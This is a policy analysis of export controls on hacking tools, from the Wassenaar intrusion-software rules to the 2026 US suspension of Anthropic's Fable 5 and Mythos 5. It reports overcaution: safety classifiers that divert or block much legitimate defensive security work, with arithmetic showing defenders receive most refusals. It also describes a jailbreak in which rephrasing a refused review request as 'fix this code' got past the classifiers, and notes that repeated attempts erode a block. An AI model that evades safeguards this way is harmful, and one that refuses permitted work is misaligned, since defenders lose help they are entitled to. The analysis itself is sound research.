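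The group also opposed controlling exploits, because researchers need them to test defences and no government could police people emailing them to each other. It wanted licensing for the infrastructure that turns an exploit into a surveillance product, such as the fake websites and fake software updates that FinFisher's customers used to infect their targets. That infrastructure is a much better target than know-how, because few researchers need a system for infecting a dissident's phone through a fake update, and the companies that sell one have offices, invoices and a short list of customers.

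Privacy International conceded that the draft American rule lacked clear protections for research, and it blamed the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for setting aside the general exemptions in the Wassenaar text. Officials' private assurances offered little protection to a researcher facing prosecution, since later officials might read the rule differently.

### Renegotiation, 2016–2017

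BIS received 264 comments on its proposal, and Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew it because of opposition. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry in a letter that the United States would not adopt the 2013 controls on intrusion software and would seek changes, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*.

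The Americans failed to get what they wanted at the December 2016 plenary, the annual meeting where states change the lists, and raised the matter again in 2017. Moussouris took part as a technical expert on how researchers disclose flaws. In December 2017 the states agreed to new notes that exempted *vulnerability disclosure* (identifying and reporting flaws) and *cyber incident response* (exchanging information needed to deal with an attack) from the control on technology. They also exempted software that only installs updates the owner has authorised. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) noted that the exemption for incident response mattered to people who fight botnets, networks of hijacked computers, because they need to share the tools that control these networks.

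Under the revised text, the researcher can send the German company her private method without a licence, but the commercial tool may still need one. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, another SIPRI study, note that the revised text did not explicitly exempt penetration-testing products or exploits. They see signs that some governments use the entry to regulate sales of exploits and the more advanced testing tools, although the drafters apparently meant to leave both uncontrolled.

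### The American rule of 2021 and 2022

In October 2021, BIS published a new rule that restructured the controls by pairing a licence requirement with a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), ACE authorises exports to most destinations. Exporters still need a licence for countries that raise national security or weapons concerns. They also lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

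This largely reverses the 2015 approach. A testing company can now sell to a French bank without asking permission, but it must find out more before selling to a government ministry in a country on one of the American lists. The rules depend mainly on who the customer is and what the customer intends to do. The product's technical description only determines whether those questions arise.

ACE is complicated, however. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's guide, describes it as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of transactions. The exception covers most destinations, but an exporter has to classify the product, the country, the type of customer and the intended use before relying on it. Independent researchers, unlike large companies, don't have staff to do this. BIS postponed the rule from January 2022 to March after receiving comments, and issued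 a revised version that May.

### Evidence of effect

Europe should be the best place to look for the results of export controls, but Bromley and Maletta found that very few states release detailed figures on dual-use licences. Britain and Switzerland publish enough for outsiders to identify the licences they grant for surveillance tools, and Switzerland also lists refusals. EU governments share their approvals and denials with one another.

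Some companies changed their behaviour. By the summer of 2015, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team said it was complying with the controls, and German officials confirmed they had received applications to export spyware. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so it had to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU. The German companies behind FinFisher filed for insolvency in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating them for exporting without a licence. In 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers over a sale to Turkey. They could bring those charges only because a licensing rule existed, which is probably the clearest benefit of the controls.

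The evidence that firms moved to escape the controls is weaker. The French exploit seller Vupen contended that the new rules covered all exploits, and its founder started Zerodium in 2015 in the United States, which had no such rule. He may have had other reasons, including the size of the American market. Aitel's prediction about American firms was never tested, because the proposal never took effect.

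There is also no good count of flaws that researchers kept to themselves. In the best-known case, HP withdrew as sponsor of a 2015 phone-hacking contest in Tokyo. The organiser blamed the legal difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the controls. The winning exploits went to vendors for repair, so HP's withdrawal plausibly delayed some fixes. One contest is a small harm compared with the alarm of 2015, but the total may be larger because researchers who decide not to report a flaw seldom say so.

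If the goal was to shrink the spyware industry, the controls have not obviously succeeded. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies making surveillance tools in 2025, of which 43 made spyware. These are the main locations of the spyware makers:

| Country | Spyware makers | Relation to Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 11 | Applies the dual-use list without being a member |
| Italy | 9 | Member |
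| India | 5 | Member |
| 15 other states | 18 | Mostly members, or states that apply the EU's list |

Most of these companies work in countries that already control their exports, and the trade continues because officials approve sales or don't look for unlicensed ones. Licensing lets a government refuse a sale, but many of these governments also want a domestic industry that can supply their own police and spies. The Wassenaar states recommend that members consider human rights when they license conventional weapons, but have never recommended this for dual-use goods. EU governments, however, must weigh human rights when the buyer is an army or a security service.

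Companies can also design around a technical list. Bromley and Maletta cite reports of firms exporting phone data extraction tools that fell just outside the specification. The EU responded in 2021 with a *catch-all* control, which lets officials require a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the buyer may use it for repression. SIPRI found that governments had made only limited use of this control.

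### Flawed idea or flawed text?

People who expect capability controls to fail can cite the record of past export controls. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, argues that export controls on software and data have done much worse than controls on physical goods. Know-how can leave a country in an email or in somebody's memory, while centrifuges have to be shipped through a port. Governments tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s and mostly gave up. The dual-use problem is also inherent, because Bratus's sealed environment for malware and a spy's control console both communicate with intrusion software, and no description of what the code does will reliably distinguish them.

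The other view is that officials wrote a bad text and then fixed it. Britain applied the 2013 wording for years without the disaster Americans predicted. The American draft caused most of the outcry, and BIS chose its worst features (the lack of exceptions, the presumption against zero-day capabilities, and the burden on a company's own offices). The loudest complaints died down after the states added the 2017 exemptions and the Americans added ACE.

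The second view explains the fight of 2015 better. Nearly all the harm people feared would have come from a proposal that never became law, so the fight isn't evidence that a well-written control would fail. But the later repairs worked mainly by narrowing the control. The Wassenaar states exempted know-how used to fix flaws, and public tools had always been exempt. The United States exempted most sales to friendly countries. The remaining rule covers commercial products and their buyers, which is closer to licensing sales than to limiting what people know how to do.

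The remaining controls seem worth keeping. They let prosecutors act against companies that sell spyware to repressive governments, and they place a fairly small burden on researchers. They have done almost nothing to limit who can find a flaw or build an exploit, and their defenders in 2015 didn't claim that they would.

### A list that has stopped changing

Adding an item to the Wassenaar control lists requires the consent of all 42 participating states, including Russia. Bromley and Maletta report that agreement has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A proposal aimed at brokers like Operation Zero, which sells to the Russian government, would need Russia's approval.

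The Wassenaar states met in Vienna in December 2025 and updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The chair announced no change on intrusion software. The next plenary is due this month. The EU has begun to add controls without the group's agreement. Its November 2025 update was the first to add items that the international regimes had not agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The September 2026 additions reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mostly concern chips and manufacturing.

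The 2013 wording also fits AI models badly. It covers software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, which would describe the exploit generators that Bratus had in mind. Anthropic did not build Claude Mythos Preview for that purpose, so the model probably falls outside the entry even though it writes exploits better than any of those generators did. The exemption for public software would probably cover an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 in any case. A government that wanted to restrict a particular model quickly would have to use a catch-all power instead of the list, as the United States did in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

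## The 2026 US restrictions on exploit-finding AI models

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department sent that letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and hacking. The order lets developers choose to show the government their strongest models before releasing them, but it gives officials no authority to license models.

### A voluntary test with a secret threshold

The text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides what counts as a *covered frontier model*. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. CISA is also supposed to help operators such as rural hospitals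 and community banks get covered models where appropriate, though a hospital with only one technician would need someone else to run them.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice. Just Security notes that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing this way, because he invoked no statute that allowed it.

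Officials finished the testing framework roughly on time. They reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies at the meeting accepted it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful attended, and that the rest of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, where the threshold lay or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders therefore can't tell how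 the framework works or how often it is used.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules from small companies that may have to follow them, and Britain's AISI has published hacking results for named models without obvious harm. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the vulnerability-disclosure group disclose.io, draws the same contrast. It also notes that officials must measure what models can find but, apart from the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, have no instructions for getting the findings to defenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

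### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to anyone but had much stricter safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests judged dangerous). In April, Anthropic had withheld its strongest hacking model from the public. Now the public had access to a stronger one, and the safeguards were the main thing preventing ordinary users from using its hacking skills.

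Researchers at Amazon tested those safeguards by asking Fable 5 to review code for security problems. They used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches. With several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, gave this account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* after Anthropic showed her the researchers' paper. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

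*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter in a call to the White House. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it needs a licence for named exports. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, took effect at once and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

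Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials knew who its users were.

Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four:

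- Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It sets up teams, and provides computing power, for joint research.
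- It works with the government and competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell how much Lutnick's letters added. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests from programmers. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

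### Three new steps in export law

Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. To base the letter of 12 June on these provisions, the department had to take three steps that it had never taken before.

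The department first had to treat a model as *technology*, which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, like the blueprint for a centrifuge. It didn't say what that other item was. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it didn't cover models as such, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

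The restrictions also depended on treating remote access as an export. Fable 5's users never receive the model, but send text to a server and get text back. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely in this way isn't an export, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. The theory of deemed exports doesn't solve the problem. An essay on the Harvard Law Review site argues that a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and that BIS has said potential access to information is not by itself a release.

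The last step extended the restriction from military spies to the whole world. Lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that officials had public evidence for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what these models can do. But the regulation applies to specific countries, and Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person everywhere. It is hard to see how giving a Canadian paralegal access raises the risk that Russian military intelligence gets a hacking tool. The government's best answer is probably that a ban on Russian users alone would be easy to evade, because a Russian agency could open an account through someone in another country. That is a sensible reason for a broad rule, but it doesn't give BIS the legal power to make one.

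Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to strike down the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the requirement within weeks, so the court may have little left to decide, and the next company to get such a letter may not know whether Commerce has the authority to send it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told members it had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. Commerce could thus shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users by itself, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences. In the equities process, even the decision about a single zero-day goes to a board on which ten agencies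 have seats.

Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of the strongest models, and that CAISI, the testing centre in another part of Commerce, is responsible for this work. Anthropic said in a post of 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair account of CAISI's view, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly made the letter necessary. Nobody has published CAISI's assessment, so the public has only the company's account of it.

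### The administration's account

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest version of the government's case the day after the shutdown. According to his post, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos. Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", Sacks said, and would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way to access it as trivial.

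Semafor reported another motive, citing a source who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The worry was plausible, since outsiders had already gained access to the restricted Mythos model once, in April, but it would be a better reason to tighten control of Mythos accounts than to switch off Fable.

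Sacks is not a neutral source. He advises the administration whose decision he was defending, and a few weeks earlier he had reportedly helped stop an order that would have given officials 90 days to examine new models, a gentler way to find such problems. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. However, Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the White House was irritated that Anthropic had shown the Amazon paper to Moussouris, whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". If the report is right, her politics were part of the discussion, even though they have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

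### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of 12 June, described the evidence the company had received as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, amounting to a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

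The statement doesn't mention any request to fix the model or take it down, so it neither confirms nor denies the refusal Sacks described. The two accounts may well be compatible. Amodei could have declined because he thought there was nothing serious to fix.

Anthropic's best evidence came two weeks later, when its staff gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was checking its own product, with hundreds of millions of users at stake, and it has not published Amazon's report. But Amazon took part in the review, and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison cheaply.

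The comparison covers what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but Sacks was worried about what else they might have got. Even if the same output was available elsewhere, a way around the safeguards would still be a reason to fix them. Anthropic, however, had set its classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work as a safety margin, and it said Amazon's researchers had unlocked only work within that margin. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, despite thousands of hours of testing.

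The dispute depends on whether "fix this code" would have led to the exploits that made Mythos Preview alarming in April. The published evidence suggests it wouldn't have. The flaws were known or planted, the work needed several manual steps, and the accounts include no example of the model combining flaws into a complete attack. Officials may have had other evidence, but they have not released any.

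### The security professionals

Moussouris went further than Anthropic. She argued that the company couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, because defenders routinely find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. In her view, a model that refused to do this would be worse at defence, while foreign open-weight models beyond the Commerce Department's reach would still do it. She is an expert on the subject and sits on one of the department's technical advisory committees, but she also runs a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and Anthropic had chosen her to read the paper.

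She was partly right about the fix. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but this also led to refusals of ordinary programmers' requests, roughly as she had predicted.

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos of Corridor sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported 42 signatures, and there were about 100 by Monday afternoon. The signers worked at companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, that other models could already do what Amazon had shown, and that the controls amounted to disarming Western defenders. They disagreed on whether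 governments should regulate AI, but agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation and open, democratic rule-making.

The signers wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits, but also that officials had taken the best tools away from defenders. These claims are in tension, because defenders lost little if other models are about as good. Epoch AI's index supports the second claim, at least for exploits. The signers had a stronger case about the Amazon technique, which did not need a Mythos-class model.

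The signers' interests are fairly clear. Security staff want the strongest tools they can get, and some signers sell products that depend on such models, as Stamos's company does. Amazon's interest is less clear. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards at all. An Amazon spokesperson told Semafor that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks.

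### Compared with Wassenaar

Moussouris saw the June letter as the 2013 mistake over again. The two controls do have something in common, since both put licence requirements on tools that defenders use. In most other respects they are quite different:

| | Wassenaar controls on intrusion software | June 2026 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Systems and know-how for building or delivering intrusion software, but not exploits | Two named AI models and remote access to them |
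| Who needs a licence | Any exporter in a state that has adopted the text | One company |
| Foreigners covered | Varies by country; the 2015 American draft spared only Canada | Every foreign person, anywhere |
| Exemptions | Public software and basic research; since 2017, flaw reports and incident response | None for two weeks, then selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| Time to correct | Four years from the text to the 2017 exemptions | 18 days from the first letter to withdrawal |

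Because the letter named two products, it avoided the worst drafting problem of 2013, and researchers did not have to hire lawyers to find out whether tools such as debuggers were covered. But the letter's reasoning applies well beyond those products. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS can treat a model as technology and remote access as export, any company selling an AI service that finds software flaws could get the same letter.

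The lack of exemptions is harder to defend. At that point Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners for defensive use, and they lost access too. Wassenaar also exempts software that anyone can buy off the shelf, because licensing it is impractical, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public.

BIS asked for comments on its 2015 draft and never put it into force, so its errors did almost no damage. In 2026, users lost access before the restrictions were debated. But one cabinet secretary negotiating with one company could also undo a bad rule in under three weeks, which 42 states that must all agree could never do. The Wassenaar states did write exemptions that any researcher can look up, whereas Commerce left no regulation showing other developers what would have spared Anthropic the restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could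 publish a temporary control under a holding category in existing export law, which would set the same threshold for every developer.

The shutdown probably did modest harm to defenders. Both models had been out for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Shutting down a model that hospitals and software firms had used for a year would do much more harm, and the same legal theory would allow it.

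### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick sent his second letter. It had already shown the model to the government. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and promised general release as fast as possible. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

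The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes these statements and concludes that the executive order's scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center, a liberal advocacy group and persistent critic of the president, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that one president can now decide in secret who gets the strongest models first, and could favour friends, relatives' investments or his own party.

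No evidence has emerged that anyone has done that, but the description of the scheme seems right. At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already described the June action as the worst form of licensing, because officials applied it after release and without an agreed threshold. A request to delay GPT-5.6 before launch was at least less disruptive than a recall.

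The delay probably did little for security, because defenders can repair only a small share of the known flaws in 12 days. A few large partners probably had time to scan their own products, but that would not have helped the maker of the X-ray program unless one of them happened to look at the program's code.

The administration has since moved to a different kind of voluntary agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, under an accord with a White House task force.

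### The bills in Congress

Almost everyone in the June dispute wanted a statute, or at least claimed to want clearer rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in circulation by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

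| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards and Commerce can block them |
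| Binding federal safety standards | No | Not the main mechanism; a licence is | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan and four others in July, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally signed on to the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the July text covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modifications, and put heavier duties on developers that spend more.

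Unlike the NSA's threshold, one based on computing power lets developers work out for themselves whether they are covered. But computing power is only a rough guide to hacking skill. Z.ai sharply improved GLM-5.3's exploit-building through further training on an existing base model, so a law based on operation counts could miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. A sensible regulator would probably use the public threshold to decide which developers' models to test, then use the hacking tests to decide what to restrict.

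Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, doing openly what the administration did with GPT-5.6. That would be an improvement in one respect, because a company that disagreed with a decision would have a statute to argue from. It would also be the most direct capability control in any of the bills.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced its outline on 19 November. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Both provisions would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which neither the June letters nor the voluntary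 scheme would have prevented.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. Open-weight models have been trailing the best closed ones by about four to seven months on hacking, so downloadable models could match today's strongest well before the first federal standard applied. The Commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Until the standards applied, the secretary would have statutory authority to do what Lutnick did by letter in June, but still no published standards for when to use it.

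## Can a control separate defence from attack?

A regulator that can block a model also has to decide what a safer version should refuse to do. The maker of the X-ray program and a thief could use the same words to ask a model to check the code for mistakes. AI developers have tried sorting requests by the task, by who is asking, and by how far the work has moved from finding a flaw towards using it.

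### Sorting by task

Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers sort security requests into three groups, as Anthropic describes them: benign, ambiguous (such as finding vulnerabilities in a program) and harmful (such as building a chain of exploits). In July Anthropic published a longer list that splits the ambiguous group in two:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
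| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Even the prohibited tasks have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

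A classifier sometimes allows harmful requests and blocks harmless ones. Anthropic therefore lets through only requests that look very clearly safe, which means blocking some that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a user who only slightly fools the classifier may reach only the harmless work it was blocking as a precaution.

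When a request triggers the classifier, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Fable 5 notifies the user when this happens. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions at launch ran without a handoff.

Security workers had a different experience. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's July list classes such work as benign. CovertSwarm, a penetration-testing company, complained in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone in security, the diverted 5% "is the job". The complaint is fair, because if security workers account for 3% of sessions, a classifier could divert every one of theirs and the average diversion rate could still be low.

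The classifier that Anthropic added after the June shutdown made false alarms more common. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

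### Why defenders get most of the refusals

Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests in a month, and 1 in 1,000 comes from an attacker. Its classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. It therefore stops 990 requests from attackers and 49,950 from defenders, so defenders make up 98% of the people it turns away. These rates are invented, but the result holds for any fairly accurate classifier when attackers are rare:

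| Attackers' share of requests | Defenders' share of blocks, if it blocks 5% of harmless requests | Defenders' share of blocks, if it blocks 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 15% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% reduces total blocks in the first row by 59%, close to the fall Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's claim to have cut blocks without weakening the safeguards is therefore plausible, but the fall in blocks can't confirm it. If the new classifier caught only 90% of attackers' requests instead of 99%, total blocks would be 20,880 instead of 20,970, and ten times as many of those requests would get through. To check the claim, outsiders need separate tests of how often attackers succeed.

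A classifier can be worth using even if most of the people it blocks are defenders. In the example, it blocks about 50 defenders for each attacker. That may be justified if the defenders lose a few minutes each and the attacker would otherwise get a working exploit for a phone. It isn't justified if the attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, because then the block achieves almost nothing.

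Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, about 70 attempts would give an even chance of success. So developers also watch accounts for suspicious patterns, train models to refuse, and look for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI).

Better design can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic has described a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, because a coded question and its answer can each look harmless alone. To cut false alarms in biology, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples. These methods help when the wording of a request shows its purpose, but not when the X-ray company and the thief write the same thing.

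### Sorting by person

According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from a break-in in who does the work and whether the owner has authorised it. *Staged access* is meant to settle both questions before anyone makes a request, by giving a model first to vetted users and only later, or never, to the public.

Anthropic began in April with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source code and to test their systems by attacking them. The named partners were large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. After using up their free credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

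In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out the maker of the X-ray program, whose customers are a few hundred hospitals. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

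The company replaced this arrangement in October with three tiers, and moved the Glasswing members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
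| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team access must attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and must show evidence of real testing work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

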